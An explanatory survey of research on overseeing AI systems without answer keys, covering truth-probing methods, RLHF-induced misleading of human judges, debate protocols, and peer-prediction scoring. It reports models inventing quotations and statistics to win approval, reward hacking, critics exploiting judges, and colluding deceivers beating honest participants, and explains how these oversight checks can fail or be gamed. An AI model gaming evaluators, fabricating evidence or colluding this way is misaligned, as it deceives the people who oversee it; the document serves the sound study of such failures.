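The first test gave the 8-billion-parameter model two solutions to a mathematics problem, one right and one wrong, and asked which was more correct. The researchers then added a line in which the questioner expressed uncertainty but said that a professor had given a certain answer. The professor's answer was randomly matched to one of the two solutions, so the remark carried no information. Most methods still lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense lowered it by less than 2.

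The researchers also used data that already contained a distraction. One set pairs statements by politicians and others with fact-checkers' verdicts. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method sorted the statements by political leaning, as intended, but nearly every method still sorted them more by leaning than by accuracy when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct. Similarly, when the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, nearly every method tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

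These results are the most troubling in the study because an evaluator who asked about facts would have received answers about politics, even though the prompts were clear and nobody had planted anything.

#### Almost everything is safe

The second test concerned rare events. CCS works best when about half the examples are true, but someone looking for malicious code will mostly collect harmless code.

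For example, suppose that ending a text with "Yes" adds 5 to some activation, and that the text being true adds 1. If every script in the training set is safe, then "Yes, this is suspicious" is always false and "No" is always true. The average for the "No" texts then includes the 1 for truth. Subtracting each group's average removes the effect of truth along with the effect of the word, so the probe has nothing left to detect.

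Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmful program. They made 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences safe, then measured how well each method ranked safe test sequences above malicious ones. When 99% or 100% were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the larger model. The imbalance did not affect this probe because it was trained on statements about numbers rather than on the commands. On the smaller model, it reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with a balanced training set.

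Imbalance was only part of the problem. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a later summary, explains that the unsupervised methods already did poorly on the balanced commands, partly because features such as length stood out more than safety.

On mathematics problems, CCS and PCA became much worse when every solution in the training set was correct, as expected. When every solution was wrong, they did at least as well as with a balanced set. The researchers had not expected the second result and don't fully explain it. An evaluator who didn't know the answers wouldn't know whether the solutions were all correct or all wrong.

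#### Questions with no right answer

A good method should also indicate uncertainty when the model can't know the answer, or when there is none. The third test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a basic part of personal liberty. Ideally, a method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and opinions scores in between.

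The researchers measured this with relative confidence. If G is the set of scores for mathematics and P the set of scores for politics, and X mixes the two in equal parts, then

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

Var(X) = ½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of G − mean of P)²

Suppose the scores for mathematics and politics have the same average and each set has a variance of 4. The result is 2/4, or 50%, which means the method is equally confident about both subjects. If the variance for politics is only 0.25, the result is 2/2.125, or 94%. If the politics scores also have an average 4 points away from the mathematics average, the result drops to 2/6.125, or 33%.

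No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. Some methods had only learned to tell mathematics from politics, which the researchers attribute partly to their artificial mixture of the two. Bootstrapping treated opinions like facts and classified all the liberal ones as correct. A user who saw only the scores could not have told its scores for opinions from its scores for arithmetic.

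### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of making the methods more robust. One was to combine unsupervised and easy-to-hard training. They trained a single probe to be consistent and confident on the hard, unlabelled questions and to match the correct labels on the easy ones. They hoped that the hard questions would reveal which concepts the model uses for them, and that the easy labels would rule out irrelevant ones such as the professor's opinion.

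The other remedy was to use many probes at once, in case one of them tracked the truth when the most prominent one did not. The researchers combined the scores of 128 or 256 directions, chosen at random or by PCA. In one version, they added each new probe unchanged if its answers matched the group's on more than half of the examples, and reversed its answers if they didn't. In another, they gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy questions.

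Both remedies helped sometimes. Using groups of PCA probes was the only method that tracked factual accuracy more than political leaning when the prompt asked for accuracy. But it did not avoid the similar trap in the online comments, and no method did reliably well on all three tests. A majority of probes can be wrong for the same reason as a single probe, because a prominent feature will affect many directions.

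An earlier paper, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), proposed removing distracting features by sorting the activations into groups and subtracting each group's average from the activations in it. Canavan and colleagues found that this made little difference to the professor's effect.

The study used bootstrapping, which takes less compute, in place of ICM, and it did not test any method that trains the whole model. Some of these untested methods might do better. The models in the study were also not trying to hide anything, and a model that deliberately interfered with its own activations would be harder to read.

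### Failures that nobody notices

The researchers found all of these failures by comparing the answers with correct labels. Without those labels, a probe that had learned to follow the professor could look just like one that had learned the truth, with a low loss, high confidence and consistent answers across training runs. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, where the method might seem to work until something went badly wrong.

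Even the published scores benefit from labels that a user wouldn't have. Canavan and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues, used the correct answers to decide which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true". They also read the activations from the layer where CCS had worked best on the ordinary mathematics problems. They advise other researchers to test new methods on data that contains the difficulties expected in use, but warn that real tasks may bring unforeseen ones.

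An evaluator without labels can still catch some of these failures by changing a part of the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer. If switching the professor's opinion from one solution to the other changes the verdict, the method is following that opinion. The evaluator can run the same test with Farquhar and colleagues' random words. This check covers only the features that the evaluator thinks to vary. A false belief that nearly everybody shares is especially hard to test for, because it isn't a sentence in the prompt that the evaluator can swap or delete.

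## Judges with too little time or information to check

People who rate a model's answers usually have limited time and often lack information they need. Researchers can reproduce this situation by giving a judge only a few minutes with a long story, or no access to it, and asking whether a model's answer about the story is right. Careful readers have already determined the correct answers, so the researchers can count how often the judge accepts a wrong one.

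The questions usually come from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). Each passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. In the experiments below, each question has two possible answers, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers found most tempting.

### More approval without more accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training on feedback changes answers that people can't fully check. One small model chose an answer to a QuALITY question and argued for it. Another wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. People judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who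 knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

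| Training signal | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise there means its mistakes became more convincing. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the judges were not putting in less effort.

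Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. It defended one wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a reader cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so judges had to rely on their own tests. One of its faulty programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

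### Misleading people without intending to

Training on judges' approval can teach a model to mislead them even if it has no intent to deceive. Suppose a model often gets a question wrong, and judges approve 40% of its wrong answers when they contain no statistics but 65% when they include an invented one. Training on that approval makes invented statistics more common, even if the model doesn't represent what the judges believe or that the statistics are false.

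Wen and colleagues call the result "unintended sophistry" because the developers never instructed the models to mislead or trained them on examples of deception. Rewarding real correctness instead raised accuracy, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the flaws in the original reward caused most of the effect.

They also tried a probe that had detected when a model deliberately trained to write flawed code was doing so (AUROC 0.993), but it did little better than guessing on the models trained with ordinary feedback. There is good reason to think the reading model often had no right answer for a probe to find.

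In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the stories short before giving them to the model. They estimate that in 86–88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward models didn't see the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could be rewarded only for sounding plausible. In their reproduction, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, to about 98% of questions.

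Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and changed the prompts. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They corrected only the version with general preferences, and they did not repeat the human study. In the programming task they found milder flaws, including instructions that were cut off for about a third of the problems.

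Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is a fair description of evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the model should lack the story too. When the evaluator doesn't know the answer, the most important case is one where the model has all the material and the reward model does not. Neither experiment covers this case, because both models lacked the story in the original and both had it in the corrected version. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that the published figures probably exaggerate how strongly ordinary training produces the behaviour. That seems right for the reading task.

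### Two debaters and a judge who has not read the story

One possible remedy is debate, in which a second AI system argues against the first before the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. Two copies of a language model read the story, and each argued for a different answer. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the debate, but not the story.

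The debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge questions it. They assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time. They also measured how well judges did with only the question and the two answers, and with the story.

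| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |

The last figure for people comes from earlier research, and Khan and colleagues expect the true figure for their questions to be higher. Even so, people who had not read the story did nearly as well after a debate as people who could read it. The debate judges' accuracy rose to 94% when the researchers kept only judgements made with at least 75% confidence, which covered 65% of the questions.

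The researchers then made the models more persuasive. A model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and another model chose the one most likely to persuade the judge, without using the correct answers. In this setting, selecting for persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debates, where an opponent could reply, but less accurate when a consultant argued unopposed.

### Why a lie might be hard to defend

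Debate relies on the claim that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. A debater with the wrong answer has to explain away every passage that conflicts with it, while an opponent may need only one such passage. The judge only has to see that the passage contradicts the answer, which doesn't require knowing the story. Khan and colleagues found that the same model was generally more persuasive when it had the correct answer, and that this advantage was larger for more persuasive models.

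Much of the judges' accuracy comes from the verified quotations. When the researchers removed them, model judges became less accurate, because a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true. Judges who saw only quotations did better than judges who also saw the arguments. The program settles part of a question the judge can't answer by checking whether the quoted words appear in the story. It can't check whether a debater has quoted them out of context or left out something more important.

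Other subjects need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data or trusted publications. Khan and colleagues point out that a model may also know things that no source states and no tool can easily verify. Their debaters differed from the judges mainly in having read a short story, and the contents of a story are much easier to convey than a greater ability to reason.

In theory, a debate between perfect debaters lets a judge who can do only a short calculation settle questions whose full answers are enormously long. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from a certain chess position. A complete answer would cover every possible reply by Black, which is far more than a judge could read. In a debate, the two sides play on from that position, and the judge only has to recognise checkmate. However, the result of the game settles the question only if both players find the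 right moves.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and reported in *Debate Update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose fatal error is very hard to find. They had no fix for these obfuscated arguments.

The problem arises when debaters break a hard claim into easier ones. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that they need to do this because an argument that is short for an AI system may be impossibly long for a person, who needs every step spelled out. In recursive debate, one side divides its claim into parts, the other side disputes one part, and they repeat this until the disputed part is simple enough to judge.

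*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether a number is prime. A quick calculation can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. For instance, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. If 15 were prime, the remainder would be 1. The same kind of calculation works on numbers with hundreds of digits, even when finding their factors would take far too long.

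Now suppose that such a number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater says it is prime. The debater divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows that there must be a false claim but can't find it, and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it at random. The dishonest debater may not know which one it is either. A judge who rejected every long argument like this would also reject the sound ones.

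The 2025 paper addresses this problem by changing the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, still divides the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of picking out the false one. The prover then chooses a part and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

In the example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% probability of being true. That implies one expected error, which fits the estimator's view that the number is not prime. A prover who can't find the false claim cannot show that any particular estimate is off. If the prover hides an error in the same way in the next round, the estimator's probability will be wrong by at most 1/1,000², or one in a million. A prover who knows where the error is could exploit the estimates, but the method is designed so that an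 estimator with similar computing power can learn to find it too.

The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their parts. The argument about 1,000 ranges is unstable because a single error reverses its conclusion. An honest prover must therefore find a stable argument, and some true claims may not have one. The result removes an important theoretical obstacle under these assumptions, but it does not show that language models trained this way would find the required strategies.

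### When the judge can already see the evidence

By late 2026, the evidence for debate was strongest where debaters could show judges material they had not seen. Results were much less consistent where judges had all the material but lacked the skill to assess it. Several studies found that debate helped less, or not at all, when judges could read the source passage themselves.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the second situation using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, another copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Neither copy had to defend a view it didn't hold. This makes the comparison with consultancy fairer than in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where half the consultants had to argue for a wrong answer.

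Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. It made no difference for the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement over a single critique.

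Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether the critic outperforms the judge before using it. That is sensible, though five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Because the test requires correct answers, an evaluator would have to run it on questions with known answers and assume that the critic keeps its advantage on the rest.

### Training with a critic

Those experiments used debate to judge answers from models that had already finished training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it as the training signal. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers kept the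 correct answers out of training and used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With one, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The critic closed about 45% of the small gap between the other two. More usefully, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak as training continued, so developers would not need the correct answers to decide when to stop.

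The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also cut off explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think a critic would probably learn to exploit the judge by default. They cite a similar experiment in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

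### People as judges in 2026

Two studies from October 2026 tested debate on people and reached different conclusions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that received consultancy instead, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is encouraging, but part of it reflects the low starting point, and 57.6% is not far above guessing.

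The debaters in this study had no tool for verifying quotations, which may partly explain why accuracy was so much lower than Khan and colleagues' 88%. The topics, the people and the length of the debates also differed. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy further, to 65.3% after the debate, compared with 45.8% before it. Among model judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

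Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied how far rhetoric alone can sway a judge. They wrote debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or the influence of information presented early. Verdicts shifted toward the rewritten side whether or not it was right, by an average of 8.6 percentage points across 369 judges (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

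Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect. They also manipulated only one side at a time and did not test what happens when both debaters use the same tricks. The effects might cancel out, or the arguments might become harder to judge. Their data also can't show which of the four tricks worked. Still, training a system to win debates would reward it for discovering tricks like these.

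Unlike these studies, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions for which neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer. It first measured the models' own views, then found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. This could help an evaluator find out what a system believes. But if both debaters are copies of one model, they are likely to share its mistakes, and the one defending a shared mistake would then be more persuasive.

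## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen open their slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because the centre of the small circle travels around a circle of radius 4, a distance of 8π, and the small circle's circumference is 2π. The question appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance exam, and the person who set it gave the obvious but wrong answer of 3, the ratio of the two radii. An evaluator who marked answers against the official one would have failed any system that answered 4.

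The next question in the slides is what a randomly chosen person in the room would say. Suppose Alice answers 4 and expects Bob to answer 3, while Bob answers 3 and expects Alice to answer 3 too. Only Alice has predicted the other's answer correctly, so an evaluator who knows no geometry can guess that she is better informed. The idea is that someone with more information can often work out what someone with less will say, but not the other way round. Unlike a judge in a debate, this evaluator does not have to follow any argument about circles.

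The same rule would rank a flat-earther above an astronomer, because a flat-earther also knows what everybody else thinks, and few people would guess the flat-earther's answer in advance. Qiu and colleagues avoid this in theory by assuming that everyone is honest, starts from the same beliefs and updates them correctly on new evidence. They think the rule probably can't be used to oversee AI systems until somebody finds a way to drop these assumptions.

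### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, turned a similar idea into a scoring rule in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. An answer earns points for being more common than people predicted:

information score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Each person also gets a prediction score, which is zero if they predict the shares exactly and negative otherwise.

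*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but in the example 80% of people say yes, and they expect 95% to agree with them. The 20% who correctly say no expect 80% to say yes, because they know that Philadelphia is more famous. Prelec's rule gives the following scores.

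| Answer | Share of people | Predicted share of "yes" | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 95% | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| No | 20% | 80% | 1.11 | 0 | 1.11 |

A majority vote would get the question wrong. A related rule from 2017, called "surprisingly popular", gets it right by choosing the answer whose share of the votes is higher than people predicted on average. Here "no" received 20% of the votes, while the average prediction was only 8%.

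The truth serum rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about other people's. Someone who enjoyed a film will usually give a higher estimate of its popularity than someone who hated it. So to the person who enjoyed it, "I liked it" looks like the answer that others will underestimate. Prelec proved that in a large group of people who share the same starting beliefs and reason correctly, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying while everyone else is honest. He designed the rule for subjective questions, like whether someone liked a film, and it rewards people for reporting what they think, whether or not they are right.

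In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the truth serum to train a language model against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear. They sampled several responses from the model to each question, scored each one as if it came from a different person in Prelec's survey, and used the scores as the training reward. The training did not use an answer key. On their true-or-false questions, the trained model changed 4% of its answers under pressure from a user, down from 23% before training, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

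Prelec's theorem may not explain this success. Mytsyk and colleagues compared four scoring rules that all make honesty an equilibrium, but only two reduced sycophancy. Those two give an answer a higher reward the rarer it is, and the researchers conjecture that this explains the reduction. They also state that the reward encourages the model to report its own belief, so a model with a false belief would learn to keep asserting it.

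### Sources, targets and experts

Participants can cheat when they are asked separately for an answer and a prediction. If the reward depended on predicting others well and being hard to predict, a participant could make honest predictions and answer the question at random. In the version of peer prediction that Qiu and colleagues use, each participant gives only an answer, and someone else makes the prediction.

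In each round one participant is the source and another is the target, and a separate model, the expert, predicts the target's answer. The expert makes one prediction without seeing the source's answer and one after seeing it. The source earns the difference:

score = log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

Suppose the expert gives the target's actual answer a probability of 0.5 before reading the source's answer and 0.8 afterward. With natural logarithms, the source scores ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or about 0.47. An uninformative answer that leaves the probability at 0.5 scores 0, and a misleading one that lowers it to 0.3 scores about −0.51.

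Participants take turns in both roles and aren't told which one they are playing, so the target also has a reason to answer properly. The expert doesn't need the correct answer. It sees three earlier questions with the participants' answers, which give some indication of how the target tends to respond. The expert's score rewards accurate probabilities. If it estimates that an answer is 80% likely, its expected score is −0.50 if it reports 80% and −0.64 if it reports 95%.

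Most answers in the experiments were 300 to 1,000 words long, so the probability of any exact answer is tiny and the scores are much larger. In the paper's example, a participant called Eve answers a question about the law of evidence with a story about a mind-reading specialist. Seeing her answer lowers the log probability of another participant's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so Eve loses 16.4 points. Two participants with sensible answers score far higher. But the one who names a single exception to the rule in question scores 34.9, slightly more than the one who answers "all of the above", so a small lead on one question is little evidence of a better answer.

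### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose two participants answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Suppose also that "yes" and "no" are equally likely and that the expert has all this information. After seeing one participant's answer, the expert then assigns a 68% chance that the other's is the same. The source's average score depends on what the two participants do.

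| What the participants do | Source's average score |
|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.07 |
| The source reverses its answer and the target is honest | −0.21 |
| Both reverse their answers | 0.07 |
| Both always say "yes", and the expert has learned to expect it | 0 |
| Both always say "yes", and the expert has not noticed | 0.31 |

Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and experts share one prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities to every combination of answers the participants might privately hold. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher payoff. The strategies in the last row of the table give a higher payoff, but they aren't an equilibrium, because the expert would increase its own payoff by noticing the pattern. This protection requires an expert that adapts, but the expert in the paper's experiments was an existing model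 with no further training.

The proof has two parts. If one participant alters its answer while the others stay honest, its expected loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. If everyone is honest, the average score for each pair is the mutual information between their answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Processing an answer can reduce this information but can't increase it.

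An honest minority can do well under this rule. Suppose one participant in eight thinks the small circle turns four times and the rest think three. The target thinks 4 in 30% of cases when the source also thinks 4, but in only 10% when the source thinks 3. If the expert knows these figures, a source who thinks 4 scores 0.11 on average by saying so and −0.05 by saying 3, even though most targets will say 3. But a false belief with the same distribution would score the same.

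Theorem 2 drops the assumption of a shared prior, because people have different experiences and developers train models on different data. It assumes instead that the priors of all participants and experts are independent draws from one population. Models trained on the same text would fit this assumption poorly. The theorem also limits how far two priors can disagree and how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's. Both limits hold, for example, if everyone gives each option in a multiple-choice question at least a 1% chance. With enough participants and experts, it is then very likely that nobody can gain more than a small amount by being dishonest.

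### A small expert and larger deceivers

To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy from 50.8%. They then had several participants, some instructed to deceive, answer each question, and an expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The questions covered 85 subjects. To restore the first model's accuracy, the researchers trained it with direct preference optimisation on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. They used the correct answers only to measure the result.

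| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

The paper's abstract describes this as most of the drop, which is a slight overstatement. It is still a good result for an expert about one-sixtieth the size of the model, and it beat training on ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge. The same training had little effect on undamaged models. The training seems to have restored answers the model could already give, and there is no sign that it taught the model anything new.

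The researchers also tested whether the scores separated honest participants from deceptive ones. The participants in each test were copies of one model, with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and some were told to write false but convincing answers. For comparison, a judge model rated each answer from 1 to 10. When the deceivers were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, its ratings were worse than guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the deceivers were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it tended to improve as the size gap widened.

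Qiu and colleagues explain this trend by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't solve the case alone has to rely on an informant, so a true account helps more and a false one does more damage than it would to a juror who could. The difference in scores is therefore larger.

The largest gaps also somewhat overstate how well peer prediction works, because the judges it was compared with were so poor. One judge with 0.36 billion parameters gave both honest and deceptive answers an average score above 9 out of 10 in every subject. The deceivers were also trying to sound convincing rather than to raise their peer prediction scores. Correct explanations tend to have a lot in common, while wrong ones can differ in many ways, so deceptive answers may be easy to catch when each deceiver invents its own separately.

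The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy varied widely by subject. Across topics in mathematics it was 0.80, and in biology it was 0.82. In the humanities it was 0.02, and in general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores there went with lower accuracy. Calculating these correlations required an answer key. Choosing an expert the way Qiu and colleagues suggest also requires some known answers, because it involves testing several experts on a few tasks.

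### Mistakes that models share

If every participant mistakenly believes that the small circle turns three times, each one is honest in the theorems' sense when it answers 3, so the theorems don't rule out shared misconceptions. The scores don't reveal the mistake either, because an expert that expects the answer 3 will give everyone a score of about zero, and one that doesn't will reward them for agreeing.

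Language models often give the same wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on a multiple-choice exam of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Across the 160 questions, the actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%, and on some questions all 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

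Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked for the informed minority that the surprisingly popular rule depends on. Five models with 4 to 235 billion parameters answered yes-or-no questions 25 times each and predicted how the votes would split. None of the five methods tested for combining the answers, including this rule and majority voting, consistently beat asking a model once. On 100 questions about events after the models' training, every method did about as well as guessing. On 35 expert-level questions, picking the answer that was *less* popular than predicted was right 80% of the time. The models were much better at predicting each other's votes than at identifying the truth.

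When several models got a mathematics problem wrong, they reached the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The researchers also showed models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, but the correlation between some models' choices was as high as 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain that, so some of the agreement between models must come from how developers build and train them. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did not test Qiu's scoring method, but it also depends on what different models' answers have in common.

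Agreement is better evidence when models make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and a group of different models chose among them by consensus. On one benchmark, the group's choice was correct 56.7% of the time, versus 36.7% for the first model's own most common answer. The paper attributes the gain to the models making different errors, and its formula for predicting the group's accuracy includes a floor set by the errors they share. The difference between these results may depend partly on the problems. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when a model's most common answer was wrong, it made up 65–87% of the wrong responses on one set of mathematics problems but 20–63% on a set of competition problems.

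An evaluator who knows where a shared mistake might come from can try to discount it. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* addresses paid workers who copy answers from a chatbot and so agree with one another without doing the work. Its scoring method measures how closely the workers' answers are related after accounting for some of the chatbot's answers. The same adjustment could remove credit for repeating a known misconception, but evaluators can't make it for a misconception they share.

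### Deceivers, codes and private knowledge

Theorem 1 shows that one participant cannot gain by being dishonest while the others stay honest. It does not cover a group that is dishonest together, and Qiu and colleagues list collusion as an open problem. In a first test, they instructed one, two or three of four participants to deceive. A single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. These deceivers were not told to coordinate, and a group that did coordinate would presumably be harder to counter.

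All the participants could also swap their answers, saying "yes" for "no" and "no" for "yes". As the table of average scores shows, this earns exactly the same score as honesty, because a reversed answer carries the same information. This is consistent with Theorem 1, under which no equilibrium scores higher than honesty but one can score the same. Mytsyk and colleagues prove a similar result for the truth serum: a group that agrees on one answering rule can't earn a higher information score than an honest group, but it may earn the same. The collusion tests did not include a universal swap, because at least one participant was always honest. An evaluator could detect such a swap with a few questions whose answers are known, unless the group could tell which answers the evaluator couldn't check and swapped only those.

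A more likely danger is that the participants all report something other than their own view. Theorem 1 covers participants that transform their private answers, but not ones that replace them with a different fact the others also know. Suppose that strong models can all predict what the evaluator would believe and a weak expert cannot. If they all report that prediction, their answers always match. An expert that starts at 0.5 and learns to rely on the match will give each source a score of ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, about ten times the honest pair's score. Evaluation simulators could then outscore honest systems, much as a probe trained for consistency can pick up whatever feature is most prominent. An expert that could predict the evaluator's belief in advance would give almost no score for reporting it, so the weak experts that did best against separate deceivers might be the wrong choice here.

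The method also gives participants little reason to report what only they know. If Alice has information that is unrelated to anything Bob or the expert knows, revealing it won't help the expert predict Bob's answers, so she gets no reward for it. In ARC's vault example, Alice could be the only system that has worked out that the camera is pointed at a photograph. Qiu and colleagues propose making the group large and diverse, so that Alice can never be sure that nobody else knows. They offer the same remedy for collusion, and describe both as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

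## Answers nobody knew: machine-checked proofs and settled forecasts

A computer can check a proof, and an event can settle a forecast, without relying on anyone's opinion about the answer. By late 2026, AI systems had given many answers that nobody knew at the time and that proof checkers or later events have since confirmed or refuted.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every complex number at which this function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a known set of "trivial" exceptions. If true, it would limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

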